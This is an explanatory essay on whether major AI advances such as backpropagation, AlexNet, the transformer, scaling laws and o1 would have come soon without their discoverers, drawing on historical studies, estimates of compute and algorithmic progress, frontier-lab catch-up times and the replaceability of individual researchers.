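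This is weaker evidence for the excuse than it first appears, because the newcomers who replaced the dead scientist took the field in new directions and did not simply finish the scientist's projects. They came mostly from outside the subfield and built on a different body of earlier work. They were also unusually likely to write highly cited papers, and the field lost little in volume or quality. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a famous scientist in that scientist's field. If so, the scientist's presence had been keeping rivals away, and a rediscovery rate measured while the scientist was alive would be too low.

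The design also can't show what a field would have looked like if its leader had never entered it. The scientists were 61 years old on average when they died and had already published most of their work, so their deaths show what happens when a field loses a leader whose ideas have already been absorbed. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their result to fields where a few huge teams do most of the research, as in particle physics. Frontier AI is closer to particle physics in this respect than to the small laboratories they studied.

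Expulsions remove many people at once. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the dismissal of scientists in Nazi Germany with bombing damage during the Second World War. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and output never fully recovered. Losing 10% of its physical capital reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and only temporarily. Borjas and Doran mention earlier work in which Waldinger found that the colleagues who stayed were about as productive as before, although doctoral students did worse without their supervisors. The departments seem to have lost mainly the work of the dismissed scientists, whom they could not replace with equally good people.

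But many of those scientists continued their research in Britain or the United States, so Germany lost much more than the world did. Waldinger's result is therefore better evidence about whether a country can replace its scientists than about when the world would have made their discoveries.

### Convergence and long delays

Civilisations that had no contact with each other often arrive at the same inventions, as Barnett and colleagues argue using the example of the Aztecs. In a more specific case from mathematics, Seki Takakazu in Japan and Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland both worked out the sequence now called the Bernoulli numbers. Their books were published after their deaths, in 1712 and 1713. A cultural trend of the age can hardly explain how two people so far apart found the same unusual sequence.

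That coincidence in time is exceptional. People in Mesopotamia were writing before 3000 BC, and people in Mesoamerica invented writing independently some two thousand years or more later. By the fourth century BC, Greek philosophers had concluded that the earth was a sphere, but most Chinese astronomers, though skilled observers, still thought it was flat when Jesuit missionaries arrived nearly two thousand years later. The history of isolated societies is good evidence that people will eventually make many discoveries, but it also shows that this may take a very long time.

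Merton treated both quick and slow repeats as signs of inevitability. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* describes both discoveries that scientists made almost simultaneously and those that someone made again years later without knowing of the first. He didn't need to separate them for his purpose, but a repeat after thirty years does little to excuse whoever made the discovery first.

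Albert Einstein's biographer Walter Isaacson thought that without Einstein, someone else would have found special relativity, but not for at least ten years. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré already had much of the mathematics, but in Isaacson's view they never made Einstein's conceptual leap, even after reading his paper. The technology writer Kevin Kelly, who believes that inventions come in a largely inevitable sequence, follows Isaacson in accepting a delay of perhaps ten years. Einstein himself said that the theory had been ripe for discovery in 1905. He and his biographer disagree this much about one of the best-documented discoveries in history, so we shouldn't expect a precise date for a less famous one.

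Some discoveries came long after they were possible. In 1899 Frank Morley found that if you divide each angle of any triangle into three equal parts, the lines nearest each side meet at the corners of an equilateral triangle. People had studied plane geometry intensively for two thousand years, but apparently nobody had thought to look for this. The modern bicycle, with a chain and two wheels of similar size, appeared only in 1885, decades after the railway. It is a weaker example because, unlike the theorem, it may have had to wait for cheap steel tubing and good roads.

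Gregor Mendel is the usual example of a scientist ahead of his time. He was a friar in Brno who bred peas for years and worked out that parents pass on traits in separate units that combine in regular proportions. He published his results in 1866, and biologists largely ignored them. In 1900 Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak reported similar results within a few months of each other, so Mendel's discovery seems to have waited 34 years. Historians still argue about how independent their work was, since each seems to have read Mendel's paper before publishing.

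A constant rediscovery rate fits the history of Mendel's work badly. A wait of 34 years suggests a rate of about 3% a year, but at that rate there would be only about a 3% chance of a second rediscovery in the year after the first. Three people are unlikely to have reached the same result in one spring unless the rate had risen sharply. Biologists had learned a great deal about chromosomes and cell division by then, and more of them had begun to study heredity by crossing plants. The rate was probably close to zero in 1866 and very high by 1900.

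Mendel's case also shows a problem with measuring a discoverer's influence by how long others took to make the same discovery. He was 34 years ahead of everyone else, but his laws had little effect until other people found them again. Without him, genetics would probably still have begun around 1900.

The same problem affects most of the long delays that historians can observe. They can see how long a rediscovery took only if the first discovery was lost, ignored or kept secret, because otherwise people would have learned it from the discoverer. Those discoveries also made the least difference at the time. When a discovery changes its field immediately, historians can't observe how long the field would have waited without it. To make a large difference, a scientist has to find something that nobody else was about to find but that other people are ready to use.

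### Trunk or branch

One such discovery was a glowing jellyfish protein, which Osamu Shimomura and his colleagues reported in 1962. They had come across it while studying how the animal makes light, a question that interested few people. Thirty years later, biologists realised that they could attach it to other proteins and watch them move inside living cells, and it became one of the most widely used tools in biology. Several laboratories tried the protein once they wanted a glowing marker, but they could do so only because somebody had already studied the jellyfish.

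This case fits Clancy's conclusion that the main trunk of knowledge is robust while the branches are not, since many people were looking for ways to see inside cells but few were studying jellyfish light. But the trunk is robust only over a couple of decades. Even if a missed discovery had a 10% chance of being made each year, the rate Clancy uses for important ideas, most would still be missing after five years. That is a long time for anyone who shares Hinton's worry about the pace of AI.

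How soon someone else would have made an AI advance depends on the conditions before its discovery. If several well-funded groups wanted the same result and were mainly waiting for cheaper chips, the chance of one of them finding it was probably high and rising, and the wait might have been months. If most of the field had dismissed the idea, the chance of someone else finding it could have stayed low for many years.

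The size of the field after a discovery is a poor guide to which of these was true. Once someone succeeds, everyone knows that the problem is soluble and roughly how to solve it, and many people move into a branch that had been neglected. If one AI researcher missed a discovery today, another might make it soon after, but most of today's researchers joined after somebody had shown that neural networks could work.

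## Whether AI's main breakthroughs had rivals close behind

The histories of six AI advances are better evidence for or against the excuse that someone else would have made them anyway than any average rate of rediscovery. For each advance, it helps to know the closest earlier work, the nearest independent rival, how many months apart the two teams were, and whether either knew of the other. If a team had read the winner's announcement, its work shows how quickly people can copy an idea, but not how soon that team would have had the idea itself.

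### Backpropagation

A neural network is made of simple units joined by connections, each with a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Backpropagation starts from the error in the network's output and works backwards to calculate how a small change in each weight would change that error. A program can then adjust all the weights at once. The units have to respond smoothly, because if they are only ever on or off, there is no way to tell from the calculation whether a small change would help. Nearly all modern AI systems learn this way, and Hinton owes much of his fame to the 1986 paper on backpropagation he published with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams.

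In a reply to a critic, reported by Synced (2020), Hinton wrote, "I have never claimed that I invented backpropagation." He said Rumelhart had invented it independently, long after people in other fields had. Hinton claimed only to have shown clearly that networks trained this way develop interesting internal representations, and he thought this demonstration had made the method popular.

*The backstory of backpropagation* traces the idea to earlier inventors. Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, worked it out in his 1970 master's thesis to study how rounding errors build up in long calculations, but almost nobody cited the thesis before the 2010s. Paul Werbos, a graduate student at Harvard, developed the method for neural networks around 1971. His committee first doubted that it would work, then told him it was too trivial for a Harvard thesis. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, declined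 to back him on the grounds that everybody knew a neuron sends either a one or a zero. Werbos got his doctorate in 1974 by using the method to forecast political change, and he didn't manage to publish it properly for neural networks until the early 1980s.

Rumelhart, a psychologist in San Diego, rediscovered backpropagation in 1982 without having heard of Werbos. When he told Hinton about it, Hinton said it wouldn't work, because he expected such a network to get stuck at solutions that were only locally the best. Hinton preferred his own invention, the Boltzmann machine, and spent over a year trying to improve it before he went back to Rumelhart's idea. None of the students in his group would program it, so he did it himself in a weekend. Meanwhile, David Parker in the United States and Yann LeCun in France were working along similar lines, and *Who invented backpropagation?* lists related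 papers by both from 1985.

The method therefore didn't depend on any one discoverer, and Rumelhart himself counted at least three independent discoveries. But it was hardly used for a decade and a half after Werbos worked it out. The people who could have helped him thought he was wrong, and Minsky later said that the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow for it anyway. As with Mendel's laws, the first discoverer was far ahead of the others but had little effect on the field.

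The field needed a convincing demonstration, and someone other than Hinton might have provided it. Terrence Sejnowski, his partner on the Boltzmann machine, tried backpropagation as soon as Rumelhart showed it to him in 1983 and found it about ten times faster. He then trained a network with 18,629 weights that learned to read English text aloud and appeared on prime-time television. Without Hinton, the field might have waited a year or so for something equally persuasive, which is much longer than Hinton's week or two but still short. The wait without Rumelhart is harder to guess, because Hinton and Sejnowski had both learned the method from him.

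### From image recognition to reasoning

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a program called AlexNet in ImageNet, a yearly contest to label photographs. AlexNet was a convolutional network, which checks every part of an image for the same small patterns. They trained it on graphics chips, which do thousands of simple calculations at once. The right label was missing from AlexNet's five best guesses for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

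Researchers at Microsoft had run convolutional networks on graphics chips in 2006, six years before AlexNet. By early 2011 Dan Cireșan and colleagues at IDSIA, a Swiss laboratory, had trained deep convolutional networks this way, and they won several image-recognition contests before AlexNet appeared. Krizhevsky's team, which built AlexNet, cited their work. But the Swiss results mostly came from small images, such as handwritten digits, and did not persuade computer vision specialists to give up their own methods. If AlexNet had not entered the 2012 ImageNet contest, a convolutional network would probably have won within the next contest or two. This is a guess, since the Swiss team had the tools but had not entered.

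The clearest tie among the six is the variational autoencoder. One network compresses an image into a few numbers with some randomness added, and a second network rebuilds the image from them. After training, the second network can turn random numbers into new images. The hard part was sending the error backwards through a random step, and two teams solved it by treating the randomness as an extra input. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling in Amsterdam posted their paper on 20 December 2013. Danilo Rezende and two colleagues at DeepMind in London posted theirs on 16 January 2014. Kingma and Welling acknowledged that the other team had worked independently, so losing either paper would have delayed the method by four weeks at most.

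The transformer drew on a longer line of earlier work. In 2014 the best translation programs used recurrent networks, usually LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a sentence one word at a time and keep a running memory of it. That year Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues in Montreal added attention, which lets the program look back at all the words of the original and weigh how relevant each is to the next word of the translation. In June 2017 eight researchers at Google introduced the transformer, which removed the word-by-word reading. It compares every word with every other word at once (self-attention), so a graphics chip can process a whole passage in parallel.

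A Google team that included Jakob Uszkoreit, who later co-wrote the transformer paper, came close in June 2016, when it used attention without recurrence to compare pairs of sentences. Facebook was the nearest outside rival. Five weeks before the transformer paper, its researchers published a translation program that also read whole sentences in parallel, but used convolutions to do so. Nobody else is known to have been building Google's design.

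Scaling laws describe a pattern in which multiplying an AI model's size, training data or computing power by a given factor reduces its error by a predictable proportion. Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu, a Chinese search company, showed this in four fields in December 2017. Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues at MIT published a formula covering both model size and data in September 2019, four months before Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known version. OpenAI then used its version to justify training GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger than its predecessor. Baidu had known about the pattern for two years but had not made a comparable investment.

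The last and newest case is o1, a model OpenAI previewed in September 2024 that works through a problem at length before it answers. According to *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up*, OpenAI disclosed little about the training, but team members said they had used reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts many problems, and rewards for right answers strengthen whatever reasoning led to them. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar model, R1, on 20 January 2025. A few hours later, *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, Du and colleagues, 2025) described another from the Chinese company Moonshot. The hosts of The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod* said the timing reminded them of OpenAI and Google racing to announce things first.

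Both companies had known about o1 for four months, so this gap measures how fast they could follow it. They may also have had more direct help. Axios' *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output* (2025) reported that OpenAI said it had seen some evidence of groups in China training their models on answers from OpenAI's models. Outside researchers mostly doubted that R1 had needed those answers. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the engineer Lewis Tunstall said he couldn't be certain, but that other labs' attempts to repeat the work suggested DeepSeek's recipe was good enough without them.

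DeepSeek had also started early. It published the reinforcement learning method behind R1, and used it on mathematics problems, in February 2024, seven months before anyone outside OpenAI saw o1. Moonshot's earlier work is less informative, because the first reasoning models Longport lists came out after o1, one for mathematics in November 2024 and one for images in December. DeepSeek would probably have reached something like R1 without OpenAI's example, though perhaps not so soon, since o1 showed that the effort was worthwhile.

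| Advance | Closest earlier work | Nearest rival | Gap | Did either know of the other? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation in neural networks (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) | Linnainmaa, 1970; Werbos, 1971–74 | Parker and LeCun, 1985 | About a year; rivals first | Apparently not |
| AlexNet (2012) | Microsoft, 2006 | Cireșan and colleagues, 2011 | About 20 months; rival first | AlexNet's team cited the rival |
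| Variational autoencoder (Kingma and Welling, 2013) | Helmholtz machine, 1995 | Rezende and colleagues, 2014 | 4 weeks; rival second | Not while doing the work |
| Transformer (Google, June 2017) | Attention, 2014; Google's sentence comparer, 2016 | Facebook, with a different design | 5 weeks; rival first | Google's team cited the rival |
| Scaling laws (Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) | Hestness and colleagues, 2017 | Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2019 | 4 months; rival first | Kaplan's team cited the rival |
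| Long reasoning (o1, September 2024) | Prompting models to reason in steps, 2022 | DeepSeek and Moonshot | 4 months; rivals second | Yes, both rivals knew of o1 |

In four of the six cases the rival published first, but the winner usually had something the rival lacked, so these cases support the excuse less than they seem to. AlexNet's team chose a harder test, and OpenAI was willing to spend money based on its curve. The winner often had a simpler version of the same idea. In May 2015 the Swiss laboratory published a way to train networks with a hundred layers by giving signals an adjustable route past each layer. Seven months later a team at Microsoft made the route permanent, with nothing to adjust, and nearly everyone adopted that version.

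Six famous cases also can't show how often breakthroughs have close rivals, for the same reason that Merton's list couldn't. Historians have searched hard for forerunners of these ideas, and some look close only because we now know what to look for.

### Without the transformer

In 2021 Gwern and Paul Christiano disagreed sharply over how much the transformer had mattered. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer, had argued early on that language models would keep improving as they grew, and Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had worked on language models at OpenAI. They were debating whether AI improves gradually or in jumps, and Christiano said the step from the LSTM to the transformer was too small to count as a jump.

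Gwern replied that almost nobody had trained an LSTM with more than 100 million weights, because beyond that size LSTMs gained little from more computing power. In a world without transformers, OpenAI might have spent $10 million on a recurrent version of GPT-3, seen poor results, and stopped. Google, Facebook and the Chinese and Korean labs that built giant models after GPT-3 would have had nothing to copy. The field would have settled down, as aerospace did when the hypersonic personal flying cars its industry had forecast in the 1950s never came. Gwern thought this was plain to see, since no better recurrent network had turned up in the meantime.

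Christiano thought the answer depended on what other people would have worked on instead and how well it would have gone, which nobody can observe directly. He also asked which step Gwern imagined not happening. By 2017 many researchers were already using attention with LSTMs. Gwern might mean that nobody proposed attention in 2014, that somebody did but it was neglected, or that everyone used it but nobody thought of self-attention. Christiano said he might agree about the consequences in some of these scenarios, but he found some of them implausible. He still considered transformers a big deal, and he offered to bet on the question. Another participant remembered Gwern once expecting most differences between designs to disappear at large scale, in which case recurrent networks might have done fine with a few changes.

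Gwern's observation about recurrent networks is weak evidence. Once the transformer had succeeded, people who might have worked on the LSTM had good reason to switch, so few better recurrent networks would have appeared whether or not the LSTM could have been improved. The same problem applies to Merton's missing rivals.

Christiano's question about the missing step matters more for the excuse, because the excuse concerns particular people. The natural test is to remove the eight authors at Google in the spring of 2017 and keep attention, Facebook's program and everything else already published. Researchers elsewhere had even tried a form of self-attention inside an LSTM in 2016. Somebody only had to combine the parts, and a delay of one to three years seems a reasonable guess. Gwern's stagnant world becomes more plausible if nobody ever thinks of self-attention, but no small group could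 have caused that by choosing not to do the work.

Later comments by the inventors and Gwern don't settle the question. Noam Shazeer, one of the eight inventors, compared recurrent networks to the steam engine at an NVIDIA-hosted event. He said people could have carried out the industrial revolution with steam, but "it would just have been a pain". In his view, the transformer made progress faster and easier, but progress was possible without it. *Transformers the Google scientists who pioneered an AI revolution* traces the scientists' collaboration to a chance conversation, which sounds like luck, though several of them had already been working on the parts. Gwern later wrote in *you could have invented transformers* that the design came from a huge amount of trial and error. If so, nobody could have deduced it, but any large group running enough trials might have found it.

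Several kinds of evidence could narrow the disagreement. Historians could ask the researchers who worked on translation at Facebook and elsewhere for their drafts and code from 2016 to 2018, and look for unfinished transformers. Engineers could scale up recurrent networks as carefully as they have scaled transformers. Newer recurrent designs such as Mamba, from 2023, have matched transformers of similar size on language, which favours Christiano, but their inventors could learn from years of transformer research. A cleaner test would train an AI system only on papers from before June 2017, ask it many times for a better translation program, and count how often it proposes self-attention. Success would show that the published research was enough to lead to self-attention, but not how long people would have taken to get there.

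### Ideas and computing power

Gwern and Christiano also disagreed about the size of the transformer's advantage, which researchers can measure. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, gathered published test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and had enough detail to use 231 of them. (Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who worked on this study, later wrote the Mechanize essay on inevitability with Barnett.) They started from a scaling law in which a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, depends on its number of weights N and the amount of training text D:

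loss = A / N^α + B / D^β

They estimated the constants A, B, α and β from the data. To allow for better methods, they made N and D count for a little more each year, as if the same model were larger and the same text longer. The yearly growth that best fits the results is their estimate of how fast methods improved.

Ho and colleagues found that the computing power needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. This adds up to a reduction of about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023. Over the same period, developers increased the computing power they used about a millionfold. To separate the sources of improvement, Ho and colleagues compared pairs of older and newer models and averaged each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. By this estimate, between 60% and 95% of the improvement came from larger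 models and more data, and 5% to 40% from better methods.

They estimated the transformer's own contribution by calculating how much more computing power an older design would need to do equally well. Their central estimate was 7.2 times, with a range from about 3 to 46. They warned that this might be too low, because the transformer may also have made it worthwhile to spend so much on computing. Another limitation was that their formula cut the transformer's loss by the same percentage at every size, so its estimated advantage hardly changed with scale.

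In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues replaced the parts of a small modern transformer with older ones, one at a time, and trained the resulting models to measure how much extra computing each older part required. Most improvements saved less than half the computing. In a separate test, they changed several parts together to see how the gains combined. Together with the switch from the LSTM, the improvements made training 7.9 times as efficient, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times. At this scale, the improvements tested did not come close to explaining a 22,000-fold gain.

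They then trained several sizes of LSTM, up to about 20 million weights, and of transformer, up to about 29 million, to compare how quickly they improved. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. At computing budgets typical of 2017, it needed about 77 times as much. Extrapolating to 2023 budgets, they estimated that an LSTM would need 352 times as much as an early transformer.

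The gap widens because the two curves have different slopes. Suppose the transformer's loss falls with computing power C as C^(−a), and the LSTM's as C^(−b), where a is larger than b. If C is measured from the point where the two are equal, an LSTM needs

C^(a/b − 1)

times as much computing to match the transformer. Gwern had made a rough calculation of this kind in the argument with Christiano. Using slopes of 0.197 and 0.167 from a study of speech models, and a budget 36,400 times larger, Gwern got an advantage of about 6.4 and suspected that the true figure was higher.

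Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of about 3,360 times by 2023. Replacing the LSTM contributed a factor of 352. Another factor of 3.7 came from DeepMind's 2022 correction of a mistake in Kaplan's scaling laws that had led developers to build models too large for the amount of text they used. All the other improvements they counted together contributed a factor of only 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes make up 88% of the gain, and both are worth much more to developers with large budgets than to those with small ones.

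These results support Gwern's view of how much the transformer helped, but not of what would have happened without it. The LSTMs kept improving as they grew, only more slowly, and none was large enough to test Gwern's claim about 100 million weights. The figure of 352 is also extrapolated far beyond the tested range, so a small error in the LSTM's slope would change it a great deal. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers well, and Gundlach and colleagues allow that similar work on the LSTM might narrow the gap, which is close to Christiano's point.

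Converting the estimates into time makes them easier to compare with the excuse that the breakthroughs would have happened anyway. Budgets for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, according to figures that Gundlach and colleagues cite. Moore's law, the rule of thumb that chips double in power every two years, gives a much slower rate.

| Estimate of the transformer's worth | Extra computing power | Years to make up at 4.1 times a year | Years to make up by Moore's law alone |
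|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, low | 3.3 times | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 7.2 times | 1.4 | 5.7 |
| Ho and colleagues, high | 46 times | 2.7 | 11 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 2023 budgets | 352 times | 4.2 | 17 |

All these delays assume that nobody ever finds self-attention or a substitute for it, and they would be shorter if somebody did. With budgets growing as they did, even a field that never had the transformer would have been delayed by roughly one to four years at first, and by more later. If the field had only cheaper chips to rely on, the delay would have been between about three and 17 years.

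### Who would have paid for the chips

If the money for computing was coming anyway, these studies support the view that the breakthroughs were inevitable. Most of the improvement came from scale, and a clever idea added no more than a few years of extra spending would have. Gundlach and colleagues also point out that a method may look unremarkable in small tests and show its value only in large ones, so bigger budgets would have made any rival more likely to see what self-attention could do.

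But Moore's law accounts for a factor of only about 23 in the millionfold increase in computation over the nine years after 2014. The remaining factor of over 40,000 came from people buying many more chips, running them for longer, and designing new ones specially for AI. At the pace of Moore's law alone, a millionfold increase would have taken about 40 years. So the hardware would have come anyway only if somebody had still been willing to pay for it.

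The early breakthroughs needed little hardware. Krizhevsky trained AlexNet on two NVIDIA graphics cards made for video games, and gamers would have kept paying for better ones whether or not neural networks worked. Google's researchers trained the first large transformer on eight chips in three and a half days. GPT-3 needed far more. Microsoft invested a billion dollars in OpenAI in July 2019, five months after OpenAI had shown what GPT-2 could do, and built it a supercomputer with 10,000 graphics chips. Ho and colleagues' chart of well-known models shows computing power rising sharply around 2018 and 2019, shortly after the transformer appeared. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, told the transformer's inventors that a whole industry was grateful to them. The order of events doesn't prove that the results attracted the money, but Microsoft seems unlikely to have built such a large supercomputer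 for a lab with no results.

By 2020, a good part of NVIDIA's revenue came from customers who wanted chips for AI. Earlier breakthroughs had helped create the computing power that, according to Barnett and colleagues, made later ones inevitable. This is a problem for their argument, which uses NVIDIA's revenue as evidence that GPT-4 arrived soon after it became possible.

People who worry about AI safety have imagined a history in which the money came late. In this story nobody founds DeepMind or OpenAI, and nobody talks about machines with general intelligence. AlexNet still wins, and the transformer still emerges from work on translation, but companies treat language models as dull office software and see no reason to make them much larger. The public notices them only in 2025. By then gaming, cryptocurrency and other uses have made chips cheaper, so a model as large as GPT-4 costs several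 million dollars to train instead of more than a hundred million. When companies realise that making models larger works, they catch up within a couple of years, having given hardly any thought to safety.

The story is fiction and relies on some luck with hardware. In it, chips improve quickly without AI customers, and the only company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines licenses its technology to others. Under Moore's law, a five-year delay would make chips only about six times cheaper, a gain little larger than one year of actual budget growth provided. Catching up quickly would therefore take a lot of money at once. Rich companies might have provided it, as they have since ChatGPT, so a late start might have delayed the most powerful systems by fewer years than the first ones.

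Investment that follows results increases a breakthrough's influence, but only if the breakthrough would otherwise have come late. Without Kingma and Welling's paper, investors impressed by variational autoencoders would have waited only four weeks for Rezende's. If the transformer would have taken another three years, Microsoft might have had no reason to build its supercomputer in 2019, and GPT-3 could have been delayed by more than three years. A success in speech recognition or Go might have attracted the same investment, but investors would have needed to see something work first.

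## What one lab or one researcher adds to the pace

Several companies can now afford to train the largest models, and they match each other's results within months. Epoch AI, a research institute, tracks this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The easiest followers to study are the companies that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or eight points on the index. Its October 2025 estimate was three months and about seven points.

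The gap varies with the skill and the type of test. In October 2026 Epoch AI put it at 6 to 7 months for cyber skills, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* gives the British AI Security Institute's estimate as 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10. Across 17 tests, *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of 4 to 6 months when the questions are public and 8 to 10 months when they are secret. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the longer figure is probably closer to the truth. But people who run secret tests often use outside hosting companies, which may make the open models perform worse than they should.

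In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days between a closed model first reaching a score and the release of each major open-weight model that matched it. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 and Amazon's Ergo was 175. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. Raschka adds that the leading labs may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case the true gaps are longer.

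If a leading lab had never existed, though, its place would mostly have been taken by rivals with closed models, which are closer behind. The scores and release dates that Epoch AI published in May 2026 can be used to calculate how long it took another lab to match each leading model.

| Leading model | Released | First match from another lab | Days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 103 |
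| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | 5 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 19 February 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 14 |

Some of these models may never have led, because most of the leads in the table are smaller than two points and the scores are uncertain. Epoch AI's best estimate for Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, is 156.6 points, with a plausible range of 154.4 to 164.9.

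The closest recent match between two labs' models came in November 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on the 9th, and by the 17th Epoch AI had compared it with OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra and found them roughly equal. Training a frontier model takes more than a week, so neither company was copying the other's release. This is better evidence than any of the open-weight gaps for the excuse that the breakthroughs would have happened anyway. But it doesn't show that either company would have got that far alone, because each had spent years learning from the other's earlier models.

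### Why catching up is easier than going first

A catch-up time, like the four months between o1 and R1, measures how fast a rival can follow a model that already exists. It is shorter than the counterfactual delay, which is how much later the advance would have come without the leader, because followers have several advantages that they would lose if there were no one to follow.

Labs that follow a breakthrough have the advantage of knowing that it can be done. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, which more runners managed once somebody had shown it was possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, though little information about it was public. A follower doesn't have to pay for the failed experiments that came before the success,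 and its researchers can persuade managers to fund an approach that would have looked like a gamble a year earlier. Published papers and gossip between researchers help in the same way.

Followers can also train their models on the leader's outputs. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude's answers. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) this way, when about four billion are enough to pass on much of the reasoning ability of DeepSeek's R1 to another model. It tentatively guesses that the technique cuts the computing power a follower needs several-fold. Followers could not save that computing power if the leader had never built its model.

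Staff moves between companies affect the comparison in both directions. A company that hires a researcher from the leading lab also gets the results of experiments it never ran, which shortens the catch-up time. But if the leading lab had never existed, its researchers would have been strengthening other companies all along.

The same is true of chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Such followers are slow partly because richer companies have bought the hardware. If one of those richer companies had never existed, some of its chips and investors would have gone to its rivals, so the time a poor follower takes to catch up may be longer than the delay the company's absence would have caused. The poorest Chinese firms would have gained less than Google or OpenAI, since American export controls limit which chips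 Chinese firms can buy.

However, competition can make a leading lab's effect on the pace larger than it looks. If leaders make followers hurry, as Hinton thinks OpenAI made Google hurry to release its chatbots, the followers' speed is a poor guide to how fast they would have moved without the leaders.

Training time is a further difficulty. Epoch AI points out that a company that understood a new model on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train its own. Training could therefore account for most of a four-month gap, whether the idea behind the model was obvious or one that nobody else would have had for ten years. If followers only copied, the gap would stay at about four months even if the leader worked at half its usual speed.

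The near ties between closed labs are more informative, at least about ordinary progress. When three companies reach similar scores within weeks by training larger models on better data, removing one would probably delay the next such step by weeks or a few months. The delay could be much longer for a new method, and neither kind of gap puts an upper limit on it. A reasonable working guess is that one leading lab brings ordinary progress forward by three months.

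### What happens to the person who didn't get the job

A lab's contribution is the work of many people, and each of them can say that the lab would have hired someone else. The difference one person makes by taking a job is

difference made = own output − replacement's output ± what the replacement would otherwise have done

Output here means how much someone's work advances AI. The last term is positive if the person who missed out on the job joins a rival lab and speeds up AI there, negative if they do something that slows AI down, and close to zero if they become a dentist. Someone who would otherwise have worked on AI elsewhere must also subtract the output they would have had there.

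The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours popularised this way of thinking and then partly withdrew it. Its early example was a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If another surgeon would have taken the job, the first has saved fewer than 100 extra lives. Early on, 80,000 Hours sometimes suggested that a person's direct effect in a job was typically close to nothing, and used this as a partial defence of jobs that might do harm. It retracted this in 2015 in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, and apologised because the idea may have put some people off valuable jobs.

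The argument for the retreat was that replaceability implies only that someone's true effect is smaller than it looks, not how much smaller. If the true effect is half the apparent one, "50% of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm". 80,000 Hours gave three reasons why the reduction might be modest, which correspond to the terms of the formula. The employer may find nobody else suitable at that salary, so the replacement's output would be zero. The person offered the job is the employer's first choice and may be much better than the second. And if the first choice takes the job, the second will do something else, with effects that are hard to trace.

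Suppose three researchers would do 100, 90 and 70 units of work a year in any lab. The best one takes a job that the second would have had, so the second takes a job at a rival lab that the third would have had, and the third leaves AI. The first lab gains 10 units and the rival gains 20. The total gain is 30, which is the difference between the best researcher's output and that of the one who left. So a researcher who compares herself only with the next candidate for her own job will usually underestimate the difference she makes, because the person who ends up leaving the field may be much weaker than that candidate.

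In that example, the number of jobs is fixed. Christiano (2013), in *Replaceability*, distinguished the immediate consequences of taking a job from its effect on the job market and on other parts of the economy. The effect on the job market depends on how employers and workers respond to pay. When one more qualified person enters a field, pay falls very slightly, so employers hire a little more and a few other people go elsewhere. The number of people in the field then rises by

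d / (d + s)

where d is the percentage by which employers increase their hiring when pay falls by 1%, and s is the percentage by which the supply of workers shrinks. If employers have a fixed number of posts, d is zero and the newcomer only displaces someone. If d and s are equal, every two newcomers add one researcher to the field. A lab that would hire every good candidate it could find has a large d, and almost the whole of a newcomer's output is then extra.

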